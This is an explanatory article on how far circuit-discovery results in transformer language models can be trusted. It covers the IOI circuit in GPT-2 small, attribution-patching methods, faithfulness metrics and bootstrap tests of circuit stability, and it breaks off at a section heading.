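# How far to trust circuit measurements in neural networks: resampling, random seeds, control circuits and agreement between methods

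## Circuits, the scores given to them, and what a sound measurement requires

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. They often study transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and often present their findings as circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components, or of the connections between them, that researchers claim produces a given behaviour, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence. They usually give the circuit a score, such as the share of the model's performance that remains after they disable everything outside it.

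Like any measurement, such a score may change when someone repeats the work. It may also be the same every time and still reflect something other than the mechanism. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, note that people increasingly propose these techniques for safety audits and regulatory compliance, where a wrong score could create unjustified confidence in a model.

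A transformer reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP, a small network that works on each position separately. All these components read from and add to a shared running total called the residual stream. A component's input is therefore the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, and researchers treat each component as connected by an edge to every later one. A component's activations are the numbers it outputs on a particular prompt. At the end, the model gives every possible next token a logit, a raw score that is then converted into a probability.

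### The indirect object identification circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit in a language model. The circuit is in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, and it performs indirect object identification (IOI), such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured performance by the logit difference, which in this example is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 prompts, the full model's logit difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

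The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes and covers 1.1% of all (head, token position) pairs. Its core algorithm has three steps: it finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other. Duplicate token heads act at the second "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads pass this signal to the last position, where it stops the name mover heads from attending to "John". The name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Other heads support these steps, two heads make the right answer less likely, and eight "backup" heads take over the copying when the name movers fail.

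To score the circuit, Wang and colleagues kept its 26 heads intact and ablated every other head by replacing its activation with its average over prompts that used the same template but three unrelated names. This keeps grammatical information but removes the information about which name occurs twice. They did not ablate the MLPs. The circuit's average logit difference was about 3.10, which is 0.46 below the full model's 3.56. The ratio of the two is the 87% that later work often quotes, and it depends on the ablation used.

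The 87% is also a ratio of logit differences. For a single prompt, a logit difference of 3.56 means odds of about 35 to 1 for "Mary" over "John", and 3.10 means about 22 to 1. Measured in odds, the same circuit would recover 63%.

### Finding a circuit step by step

Wang and colleagues worked largely by hand, tracing influence back from the output one group of heads at a time. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the workflow common to this and similar studies. Researchers pick a behaviour, a set of prompts and a metric, decide how finely to divide the model, and then run many patching experiments to remove the parts the behaviour does not need. Most current methods automate the patching roughly as follows.

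1. Pair each clean prompt with a corrupted prompt that lacks the information the behaviour depends on. For IOI, one can change the second "John" to "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely.
2. Run the model on both prompts and store the activations.
3. Run the clean prompt again with one edge patched, so that this edge carries its activation from the corrupted run. The change in the metric is the edge's effect on that prompt.
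4. Repeat for every edge and every prompt pair, and average each edge's effects over the prompts.
5. Keep the edges with the largest averages in absolute value, up to a chosen number or above a chosen threshold, and drop any that no longer connect to the rest.

Taking the absolute value in the last step keeps edges that work against the right answer, because they are also part of how the model does the task.

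Conmy and colleagues' own algorithm, ACDC, instead removes edges one at a time. It starts at the output and works backwards, permanently deleting an edge if doing so changes the model's predictions by less than a threshold. On a task where GPT-2 small must complete a date range with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had found.

Patching every edge is slow. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and by Méloux and colleagues' count an exact calculation takes two runs of the model per edge and prompt, which for 1,000 prompts comes to about 65 million runs. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, therefore replaced the patching with an estimate, edge attribution patching (EAP). It uses the gradient, the rate at which the metric changes as the edge's activation changes, and assumes that this rate holds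 all the way from the clean activation to the corrupted one:

EAP score = (a_corr − a_clean) · g_clean

Here a_clean and a_corr are the edge's activations on the two prompts, g_clean is the gradient of the metric on the clean prompt, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. One backward pass gives the gradients for all edges, so each prompt pair needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges the model has.

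The straight-line assumption can fail badly. Suppose the metric equals an activation up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that, and the activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching the edge lowers the metric from 1 to 0, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the edge gets an EAP score of zero. Syed and colleagues compared EAP scores with the effects of real patching in a small model that completes Python documentation, and the fit was fairly weak (R² = 0.27). EAP still recovered the circuits from earlier manual studies better than ACDC did overall.

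Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed the flat-gradient problem with EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. They blend the two prompts in m steps, from mostly corrupted to fully clean, take the gradient at every step, and average:

EAP-IG score = (a_corr − a_clean) · (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_m) / m

Hanna and colleagues use m = 5. If the activation in the example grows evenly along the path, it takes the values 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first point and 0 at the rest, so the average is 0.2 and the score is (0 − 3) × 0.2 = −0.6. The true effect is −1, and more steps would bring the estimate closer to it. Using five steps takes about five times the gradient work, but the edge could now enter the circuit.

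### What the scores measure

Faithfulness is the degree to which a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when researchers ablate everything outside it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, write it as a ratio:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the metric, C the circuit, N the full network and ∅ the network with everything ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing beyond the ablated network, and 1 means that it matches the full model on the metric. Hanna and colleagues use the same ratio and take the model's performance on corrupted prompts as the zero point.

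Wang and colleagues defined faithfulness differently, as the gap |F(M) − F(C)| between the average logit differences of the model and the circuit. Their 87% is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's, 3.10 / 3.56, without subtracting the fully ablated model's logit difference from either. It equals the ratio above only if the ablated model's logit difference is zero. If it were 0.5, the same circuit would score (3.10 − 0.5) / (3.56 − 0.5), or 85%.

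The ratio can also exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out heads that make the right answer less likely may outperform the full model. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers use faithfulness for two purposes and often mix them. A higher score is better when the goal is to find the parts that help performance, but a score of exactly 1 is best when the goal is to find all parts that affect it. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) avoids the ambiguity by reporting unfaithfulness, |1 − faithfulness|, for which lower is always better.

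Circuit error is a cruder measure, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares all the probabilities instead of only the top answer. If the model gives token t the probability P(t) and the circuit gives it Q(t), the divergence is the sum over all tokens of P(t) × ln(P(t) / Q(t)), which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

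The same circuit can score very differently on these measures. Suppose a model gives "Mary" 90% and "John" 10%, and a circuit gives them 60% and 40%. Both answer "Mary", so the circuit error is zero, which is a perfect score. The KL divergence is 0.23. The logit difference falls from 2.20 to 0.41, which is a faithfulness of 18% with a zero point of 0. In practice the scores often differ less than this. Méloux and colleagues found that circuit error and KL divergence were highly correlated in all their experiments.

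Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) tests a more specific claim, about what a part of the model represents. Suppose we hypothesize that certain activations in GPT-2 small encode whether the repeated name is the first or second of the two names introduced. In "Mary and John … John gave a drink to", it is the second. A researcher replaces those activations with the ones from a prompt in which it is the first. If the hypothesis is right, the model should treat "Mary" as the repeated name and answer "John". *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines IIA as the proportion of such swaps that have the effect the hypothesis predicts.

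*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which IIA is the proportion of prompt pairs on which the swap works for every variable in the hypothesis. If the swap works on 90% of pairs for each of three variables, independently of one another, the looser definition gives an IIA of 90% and the stricter one gives 73%. The same paper notes that IIA does not show where the failures are. An IIA of 90% could mean that the failures are scattered, or that the swap always fails on one kind of sentence that makes up a tenth of the data.

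### Two things that can be unstable

When someone reports that a circuit result is unstable, they may mean the score or the circuit.

Wu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of variance in circuit measurements. Sample-wise variance is how much a fixed circuit's score fluctuates from prompt to prompt. For example, the 26 heads of the IOI circuit can score something other than 87% when run on new prompts. Resampling variance is how much the circuit itself changes when the whole search is repeated on a fresh batch of prompts, which can return a different set of edges.

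Researchers usually compare two circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Identical circuits score 1 and circuits with no common edge score 0. Two circuits of 100 edges that share half their edges score only 50/150, or 0.33. That is still far above chance, since two random sets of 100 edges from GPT-2 small's 32,491 share 0.3 of an edge on average, for a Jaccard index of about 0.002.

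Méloux and colleagues explain how small changes in measurements can produce large changes in a circuit. They treat circuit discovery as statistical estimation, where the quantity to estimate is each edge's average effect over all the pairs of clean and corrupted prompts the task could produce. Researchers have only a sample of pairs, so they average over the sample and apply a selection rule to the averages to choose which edges to keep. For example, a rule might keep the two edges with the largest average effects from three candidates, whose averages are 0.50, 0.31 and 0.30. On a new sample the averages are 0.49, 0.30 and 0.32. No average moved by more than 0.02, but the third edge has replaced the second, and the Jaccard index between the two circuits is 0.33. The faithfulness of the two circuits may still be nearly the same. A stable faithfulness score is therefore no evidence that the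 circuit is stable, and error bars on the score don't show how much the circuit varies.

### Reliability, validity and calibration

Psychologists met similar problems with intelligence and aptitude tests, and classical test theory, which grew out of work by Charles Spearman in 1904, gives the basic terms. It splits each observed score into two parts:

observed score = true score + error

The true score is the average that would result from an unlimited number of independent repetitions. The error averages zero and has no correlation with the true score. It follows that the variance of the observed scores (their spread, as the average squared distance from the mean) is the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors. Reliability is the part of the spread that reflects real differences:

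reliability = true-score variance / observed variance

Nobody can observe a true score, so testers estimate reliability indirectly, for instance by giving two equivalent versions of a test and correlating the results. For a circuit score, two separate sets of prompts can serve as the two versions.

A measurement's reliability depends on how much the things being measured differ. If a bathroom scale's errors have a standard deviation of 1 kg, its error variance is 1. Among adults whose weights have a standard deviation of 15 kg, its reliability is 225 / (225 + 1), or above 0.99. Among boxers in one weight class, whose weights have a standard deviation of 1 kg, its reliability is 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.5, so half the variance in its readings is noise. Similarly, a faithfulness score could easily separate a good circuit from a useless one but be of little help in ranking two good ones.

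Now suppose the scale has a bent spring and always reads 5 kg too high. Someone who steps on it ten times gets the same wrong weight each time. The scale is perfectly reliable, and no number of repetitions would expose the fault, because the true score in classical test theory is the long-run average of the readings, which includes the extra 5 kg. But the scale lacks validity, the degree to which a measurement reflects what it is supposed to measure. Validity also requires reliability, so a scale that gave a random number each time could not be valid either.

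The IOI circuit shows why validity needs its own tests. Wang and colleagues disabled all the name mover heads, which write the answer, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over. They also built a naive circuit without the backup heads or the heads that push against the right answer. It came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit did, so it looked at least as good on faithfulness alone. But when they removed further heads from both the naive circuit and the full model, the model often kept working where the circuit failed. The faithfulness score had not revealed the missing heads, and testing more prompts would not have helped.

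For this reason Wang and colleagues added two criteria. Completeness requires that the circuit and the model stay similar when the same heads are removed from both, and minimality requires that every head in the circuit makes a difference in some condition. The 26-head circuit did well on completeness when they removed heads at random or a class at a time. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by as much as 3.09, about the size of the circuit's entire logit difference.

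To calibrate a score is to find out what its values mean. This requires knowing its error (how much it varies when nothing relevant has changed), its value when there is nothing to find, and its value when the right answer is known. With a bathroom scale, you could learn these by weighing yourself several times, reading the empty scale, and putting a 20 kg weight on it.

All of this takes more work for circuits. Estimating the error requires repeated runs with new prompts, and also with new random seeds and analysis settings if the claim is meant to hold across those. The faithfulness formula gives an empty circuit a score of zero by construction, but a more useful comparison for a real circuit of 100 edges is a random circuit of 100 edges, whose score the formula doesn't fix. Known answers are the hardest to get, because nobody has a complete and certain account of how GPT-2 small does anything.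 Researchers get around this by building models whose mechanism they know in advance. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on tiny transformers compiled from a written program, and Mueller and colleagues trained a model to carry out IOI through a circuit they designed. Because they knew the true edges, Mueller and colleagues could grade a discovery method by how often it ranks a true edge above a false one. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, and a perfect method scores 1.

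## Four views of what an unstable circuit means

Suppose two researchers look for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, using the same method on different samples of prompts, and their circuits share only half of their edges. They could conclude that their samples were too small, that the method is poor, or that the model has more than one way of doing the task. They could also decide that the overlap hardly matters, because neither has shown that their circuit causes the behaviour. Researchers have defended versions of all four conclusions.

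### A circuit is an estimate

Méloux and colleagues treat circuit discovery as statistical estimation, so in their view the circuit a search finds depends on the sample and the analyst's choices as well as the model. Other sciences report such results with a measure of uncertainty. Without one, readers can't tell how much the circuit might change with a different sample or different choices.

They tested EAP and its variants but argue that the problem is more general. Any method that looks for a small circuit has to combine scores over a limited sample and apply a cut-off, so even exact scores on each prompt would not remove the instability.

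Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from non-identifiability, in which several circuits satisfy the criteria equally well, so even unlimited data would not single one out. Non-identifiability would make circuits unstable, but so would a small sample or a rough gradient approximation, and they accept that better work could reduce some of the variation. They claim only that the instability, whatever its cause, is large enough to undermine how researchers now report circuits. They also suggest that describing a distribution over possible circuits may be more fruitful than looking for one true circuit. The circuits found on bootstrap samples would be a first approximation of that distribution.

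This claim is modest and hard to refute. However, an error bar describes the uncertainty about an average, and the average may be the wrong thing to estimate. Suppose an edge has an effect of 0.6 on half of the prompts, which share one sentence pattern, and an effect of 0 on the other half, which share another. With enough prompts, the error bar around the average effect of 0.3 becomes tiny, although the edge doesn't have an effect of 0.3 on any prompt.

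### Better methods can remove much of the instability

Other researchers treat the instability as a fault to fix. Wu and colleagues trace part of it to the scoring formula in EAP-IG, which gives every step between the corrupted and clean prompts the same weight, even if most of the activation's change happens in one step. Their method, CEAP, weights each step's gradient by how much the activation changes in that step. They regard EAP-IG as a noisy version of CEAP and expect less noisy scores to give more consistent circuits across different samples of prompts.

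Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, describe instability as overfitting. For example, a circuit found on photographs of crocodiles on land may perform poorly on crocodiles in water, because the search also picks out components that reflect accidental features of the dataset. Their remedy is to run any discovery method on many random subsets of the data and count how often each component enters the circuit. They certify components that almost always enter as in the circuit, and those that almost never enter as out of it. The procedure abstains on the rest and leaves them out of the final circuit. They prove that, with a stated level of confidence, the certified decisions would stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced up to a certain number of examples.

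Anani and colleagues argue that a circuit's unstable components are often spurious. In an image model's circuit for digital watches, the neurons they discarded responded mostly to things that appear alongside watches, such as hands and wrists. They conclude that reliable circuit discovery is possible.

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) applies a similar idea to the analyst's choices. It prunes a single map of the model's connections under several combinations of thresholds and scores each edge's stability as the share of combinations under which the edge survives. Edges that survive all of them form the core, those that survive at least half are "contingent" alternatives worth reporting, and the rest are noise.

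Parekh calls this a problem of uncertainty over explanations, which is close to how Méloux and colleagues put it, but they treat the uncertainty differently. If an edge appears in 60% of the repeated circuits, Méloux and colleagues would keep the 60% as part of the result. Parekh would list the edge as contingent, and Anani and colleagues, at their usual settings, would drop it.

Dropping such edges has two weaknesses. First, the guarantee covers small edits to one dataset, so it doesn't protect against a flaw that runs through all of it. If every photograph of a crocodile included a river, a neuron that responds to rivers could enter the circuit on every subset and be certified. Second, when two edges carry the same information, the search may keep one or the other about half the time. Each then gets about half the votes, so both drop out, although the model needs one of them. Anani and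 colleagues report that their circuits are at least as accurate after the removals, which suggests that such losses were small on the tasks they tried.

### The variation is real, or it is harmless

Wu and colleagues argue that the circuit changes with the wording of the prompts because the model really uses different parts for different templates, so they do not expect better scoring to remove all the variation. A person can do IOI with one procedure whatever the wording, but a model may have learned something closer to a list of special cases, with one procedure for each kind of sentence. In that case, averaging edge scores over mixed templates blends several circuits into one.

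If this is right, a complete circuit for a task will be hard to find, because people can phrase a task in endless ways and no researcher can try every template. A change made to a circuit found on some templates may also not work on others. In one case, Wu and colleagues patched a circuit from one sentence into another to encourage plural verbs, but the model favoured singular verbs instead. They suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit, but acknowledge that nobody yet has a principled way to find such sets.

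They are less worried when a fixed circuit's faithfulness varies from prompt to prompt, which they call "largely benign". Faithfulness is a ratio, and its denominator can be close to zero. Suppose the zero point is 0 and, on one prompt, the full model's logit difference is 3.0 and the circuit's is 2.8. The unfaithfulness is |1 − 2.8/3.0|, or about 0.07. On another prompt, the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21. The gap is again 0.2, so the circuit has not failed any worse, but the unfaithfulness is |1 − 0.21/0.01|, or 20.

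Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that differences between circuits can be harmless. They kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits for rare and common words had different edges, as if the model had specialised, but each worked nearly as well on the other's prompts. They call this "phantom specialization".

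One view is that the instability comes from redundancy. If a model has several routes to the same answer, a method that removes edges one at a time has to keep some routes and delete others, and tiny differences between prompts can decide which survive. Repeated searches would then return interchangeable circuits, with different edges but the same computation. On this view, the circuits found can vary widely without casting doubt on what the model computes, but no single one can be considered the only correct circuit.

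Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that different edges are not enough to show different mechanisms, and that researchers should also run each circuit on the other condition's prompts. This conclusion challenges Wu and colleagues' case for separate template circuits, which rests mainly on differences in edges and edge scores. The two findings could both still be true. Unlike changing how common the words are, changing the template alters the structure of the sentence, and a model may well need different computations for different structures. The example with singular and plural verbs suggests this, but it is only one example.

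### Validation is not identification

A circuit could be the same on every run without causing the behaviour. Lin and Liu (2026) argue this in *Position* using the concept of identification from econometrics. A causal claim is identified if the evidence and stated assumptions are enough to establish it. An economist who claims that a training scheme raised wages must explain why the people who joined it are comparable with those who didn't. Without that assumption, even a precisely measured difference in wages could have another cause.

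Interpretability researchers, Lin and Liu argue, often skip this step. They report a validation metric such as faithfulness, which measures what changed when they intervened, and treat it as proof that they have found the mechanism. The slogan "validation is not identification" refers to this gap. For activation patching they list three assumptions that would close it:

- The circuit includes all the causal pathways for the behaviour.
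- Patching does not activate parallel pathways that are normally dormant.
- The metric captures the property that the claim is about.

A high score does not establish any of these. As Lin and Liu recount, Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that researchers can patch a direction in a model's activations, get the change in behaviour they expected, and still be wrong about which direction the model uses. IIA has a similar weakness, because its search for matching activations may find a spurious match that scores well.

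Lin and Liu audited ten well-known interpretability papers to find out how common the problem is. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions in passing. None included a test that could have shown an assumption to be false, and three had a partial sensitivity analysis. Five offered a validation metric as support for a causal claim without separating validation from identification, including the IOI paper by Wang and colleagues and the ACDC paper by Conmy and colleagues. Three more did so with caveats. The remaining two separated validation from identification, and both were mainly critiques of existing methods.

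One person did the coding, and Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so they do not present the counts as estimates for the whole field. In a larger audit, two coders rated 30 papers and again found no dedicated section, but they saw only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, so they could hardly have found one in the main text. By their ratings, 19 or 26 of the 30 papers substitute validation for identification, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements. The coders' agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was 0.26 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but it could also mean that the coding rules were unclear.

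Lin and Liu are also somewhat unfair in writing that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the problem of parallel pathways, since Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads and tested their circuit for completeness. But Wang and colleagues did not list the conditions under which their causal claim would hold. Lin and Liu want all such papers to do this, and the argument for it is logical and does not depend on the audit.

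Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, question the faithfulness score itself. They observe that researchers often treat circuit discovery as a search problem, in which more data or better optimisation will eventually turn up a better circuit. This only works if better circuits get higher scores. But ablating everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the parts inside it, which Geng and colleagues call "context distortion". A circuit may therefore score well because it copes with the altered inputs, not because it does what the intact model does. They report pairs of equally large circuits in which the one with the higher faithfulness score reproduced the model's answers less well. They also acknowledge that even a circuit that reproduces the answers well may not be the model's actual mechanism.

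Neither paper is mainly about repeatability, but both arguments make it secondary. If the score favours the wrong circuit, a perfectly stable search will return the wrong circuit every time. Repeatability still matters, because if a search keeps returning different circuits, nobody can claim that any one of them is the mechanism, unless they turn out to be parts or versions of the same computation.

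Lin and Liu also consider the objection that mechanistic interpretability is engineering and not causal science, although they don't name anyone who holds this view. An engineer might not care whether a circuit is the true mechanism as long as it helps fix a fault. Lin and Liu reply that such work can avoid causal language. It would still need some stability, since a fix that works on one set of prompts may fail on the next.

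### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to questions that researchers can at least partly test:

1. How much does a circuit change on a new sample of prompts? Sampling noise should shrink as the sample grows, but differences between templates should remain.
2. Does the circuit survive a new random seed, a retrained model or a larger one? If larger models have more redundant routes, as Bayat Makou and colleagues suspect, their edges should be less stable even when their circuits work equally well.
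3. When a change of settings produces a different circuit, does the new circuit do the same thing as the old one? If so, a low Jaccard index is less alarming.
4. Does the circuit score better than controls that should fail, such as a random circuit of the same size? If it doesn't, error bars on its score are of little use.
5. Do different methods find similar circuits for the same task, and different circuits for different tasks? Agreement is more convincing when the methods do not share the same flaws.
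6. Does the better circuit get the higher score? Those who hope to solve the problem with better search need the answer to be yes, at least most of the time.
7. How much of the instability do better methods remove, and do they discard anything that the model needs?
8. What should researchers report alongside a score? The candidates include error bars, a stable core, separate results for each template and a list of assumptions.

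## Drawing a new sample of prompts

The most direct way to measure how much a circuit depends on the prompts is to repeat the study with new ones. Researchers often have only one dataset, so they use the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by resampling the existing data. With a dataset of 1,000 prompts, the researcher draws 1,000 at random with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all. The researcher recalculates the result on this sample, then repeats both steps many times. The spread of the results estimates how much they would vary between real samples.

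A researcher can recalculate either the score of a fixed circuit or the circuit itself, and the two procedures answer different questions.

### An interval for the score of a fixed circuit

Suppose someone has a circuit for IOI and wants an interval around its faithfulness.

1. Before searching for the circuit, set aside n pairs of clean and corrupted prompts and keep them out of the search.
2. On each of these pairs, measure the logit difference of the full model, the circuit and the fully ablated model, and store the three numbers together.
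3. Draw n of these triples with replacement.
4. Calculate the faithfulness from the totals, as the sum of (circuit − ablated) divided by the sum of (full − ablated).
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 1,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results are the ends of a 95% interval.

Only step 2 runs the model, so the procedure takes little compute. Step 1 matters because a search keeps the edges that did well on its own prompts, partly by luck, so the circuit's score on those prompts tends to be too high. Méloux and colleagues say it is common practice to score a circuit on the prompts used to find it, and they do so themselves.

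The interval covers the score this one circuit would get on an unlimited supply of prompts from the same source. It doesn't account for how the result might change with other templates or if the search for the circuit were repeated.

The interval's width depends on how closely the circuit follows the model from prompt to prompt. For example, the IOI circuit scores 87% with a zero point of 0, and the model's average logit difference is 3.56. If the circuit's logit difference typically differs by 1.0 from 87% of the model's, the standard error over 100 prompts is 1.0 / (10 × 3.56), or 2.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 81% to 93%. With 1,000 prompts, it runs from about 85% to 89%.

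Step 4 divides totals because faithfulness is a ratio, and the average of the ratios for each prompt can differ greatly from the ratio of the totals. Suppose the model's logit differences on three prompts are 4.0, 2.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.6, 1.8 and 0.4. The three ratios are 0.9, 0.9 and 4.0, which average 1.93. The ratio of the totals is 5.8 / 6.1, or 0.95. The third prompt dominates the average of the ratios, although the circuit and the model differ by only 0.3 on it, less than on the first prompt.

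Wu and colleagues recommend the ratio of totals for this reason and because it matches how the search works. Methods such as EAP-IG average each edge's score over the prompts, which in effect scores the edge on the model's total behaviour. Hanna and colleagues and Wang and colleagues also use averages over the whole dataset.

The ratio of totals can also hide errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the model's logit difference is 2.0 on each of two prompts and the circuit's is 3.0 on one and 1.0 on the other, the ratio is 1, even though the circuit is off by 50% on both. Reporting the average absolute error as well, which is 1.0 here, would reveal this.

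### An interval for the whole search

To learn how much the circuit itself depends on the sample, the researcher has to repeat the search.

1. Set aside some prompt pairs for scoring, and draw n pairs with replacement from the n that remain. Each clean prompt stays with its corrupted partner.
2. Run the complete search on this sample with all settings fixed, including the cut-off and the removal of edges that no longer connect.
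3. Store the list of edges, and score the circuit on the pairs from step 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on, say, 100 resamples.
5. Report the average Jaccard index over all pairs of circuits, the share of resamples in which each edge appears, and the spread of the scores.

The order in step 1 matters because resampling before splitting the data could put copies of the same prompt on both sides of the split.

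For EAP and similar methods, much of the resampling takes little compute. A researcher can store each edge's score on every prompt once, then average the stored scores again for each resample. For GPT-2 small and 1,000 prompts, this means storing about 32 million scores. This doesn't work for ACDC, because each decision to remove an edge depends on the earlier ones.

The results measure how much the search's output varies across datasets of this size from this source, with these search settings. A biased method can choose the same wrong edge every time, so an edge's appearance in 90% of the resamples doesn't mean there is a 90% probability that the model uses it. The 4,950 pairs formed by 100 circuits are not independent measurements, so dividing the standard deviation of their overlaps by the square root of 4,950 would give a far too narrow interval.

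*Neural FOXP2* (2026), which presents a method for steering a model towards a chosen language, uses both kinds of bootstrap. The first re-estimates the steering directions in the model's activations and measures how much they turn between resamples. The second resamples only the evaluation prompts, to get intervals for the gains. The paper then combines the two results into one weighted stability score, which doesn't show whether the directions or the gains are less stable. For example, with equal weights, a stability of 0.55 for the directions and 0.95 for the gains gives the same score as 0.75 for both.

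The features in a circuit can change with the sample of prompts while a steering vector computed from them stays nearly the same. *CircuitSteer* (2026) finds circuits of features, which are patterns that a separately trained network extracts from a model's activations, and averages the features' directions into a vector that steers the model's behaviour. Two draws of example prompts for Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, produced circuits with a Jaccard index of 0.77 on a toxicity task and 0.58 on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The steering vectors were much more alike, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. An average over many features changes little when only a few of them change. However, this evidence is weak because it comes from only two draws.

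### When resamples are too much alike

Some researchers prefer to draw subsamples without replacement, for instance a random 80% of the prompts each time. The results then vary much too little, because any two such subsamples share at least three quarters of their prompts. For a subsample of m prompts out of n, the variance of an average is

(σ² / m) × (1 − m/n)

where σ² is the variance between prompts. The second factor appears because the subsample uses up part of a finite dataset. At 80% the formula gives 0.2/0.8, or a quarter, of σ²/n, which is the variance that an interval for the full dataset should reflect. The standard deviation is therefore half of what it should be, and so is the width of the interval. An interval of ±2 points should be ±4.

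For an average, multiplying every deviation by the square root of m / (n − m) corrects the spread. This factor is 2 when the subsample contains 80% of the prompts and 1 when it contains half, so half-samples need no rescaling. A Jaccard index is not an average and has no such simple correction, so half-samples or an ordinary bootstrap are safer for it.

This problem barely affects small subsamples if the researcher treats them as small studies. Wu and colleagues drew four subsamples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000. Each subsample is about 10% of the full set, so the second factor in the formula is about 0.9. Their circuits should therefore vary almost as much as circuits from fresh sets of 1,000, but more than circuits from fresh sets of 10,000. The same applies to early bootstrap intervals such as those in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for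 Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024), which evaluated circuits 50 times, on 500 data points each time, in a network that recognises handwritten digits. The width of these intervals reflects the variation between studies with 500 data points, whatever the size of the full dataset.

*Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (2009) shows that the ordinary bootstrap gives too much confidence in a ranking when some items are nearly tied. This matters particularly for circuits because circuit discovery ranks edges and keeps the top ones, and edges near the cut-off are nearly tied.

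If two edges have exactly the same true effect, two fresh samples of prompts will rank them in different orders half the time. But in any one dataset, one edge will be ahead by chance, and bootstrap samples drawn from that dataset will tend to keep the same order. Averaged over possible datasets, the order differs between two bootstrap samples only a third of the time. Drawing fewer prompts than the dataset contains, still with replacement, makes the order change more often. In an example that ranks schools, the same paper draws 35.5% of each school's data for this purpose.

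### How much circuits changed between samples

Méloux and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind, using EAP-IG. The models were GPT-2 small, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B (about a billion parameters) and a version of that Llama model trained further to follow instructions. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than (completing a date range with a later year) and subject-verb agreement (choosing a verb that fits a singular or plural noun). They ran the search on each of 100 bootstrap resamples and, for comparison, on fresh datasets and paraphrased prompts.

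The table gives the average Jaccard index between circuits.

| Task and model | Bootstrap | Fresh datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
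| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Agreement, Llama-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

The averages in the last row aren't directly comparable, because the agreement prompts weren't paraphrased and the last column therefore covers fewer cases. On the five cases that all three columns share, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. The 1.00 for GPT-2 small on agreement also means little, because the search on the original dataset found a circuit with only one edge.

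The other circuits were small too. On the original dataset, EAP-IG found 20 edges for IOI in GPT-2 small and 7 in each Llama model. In circuits this small, changing very few edges can produce a low overlap. For example, if two 7-edge circuits share five edges, they have nine distinct edges in total, so their Jaccard index is 5/9, or about 0.56.

How the search builds circuits may magnify these changes. It takes the 30 highest-scoring edges, adds more if those form no path from input to output, and drops any that don't connect. If three edges form a chain and the middle one misses the cut-off, the search may drop the other two as well because they no longer connect. This could help explain why the overlaps for IOI in Llama varied so much, with an average of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.33.

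In GPT-2 small, the overlaps clustered around several values. Méloux and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the search can settle on several distinct circuits. A few borderline edges that enter and leave the circuit together would also produce such clusters.

### Why the circuits change

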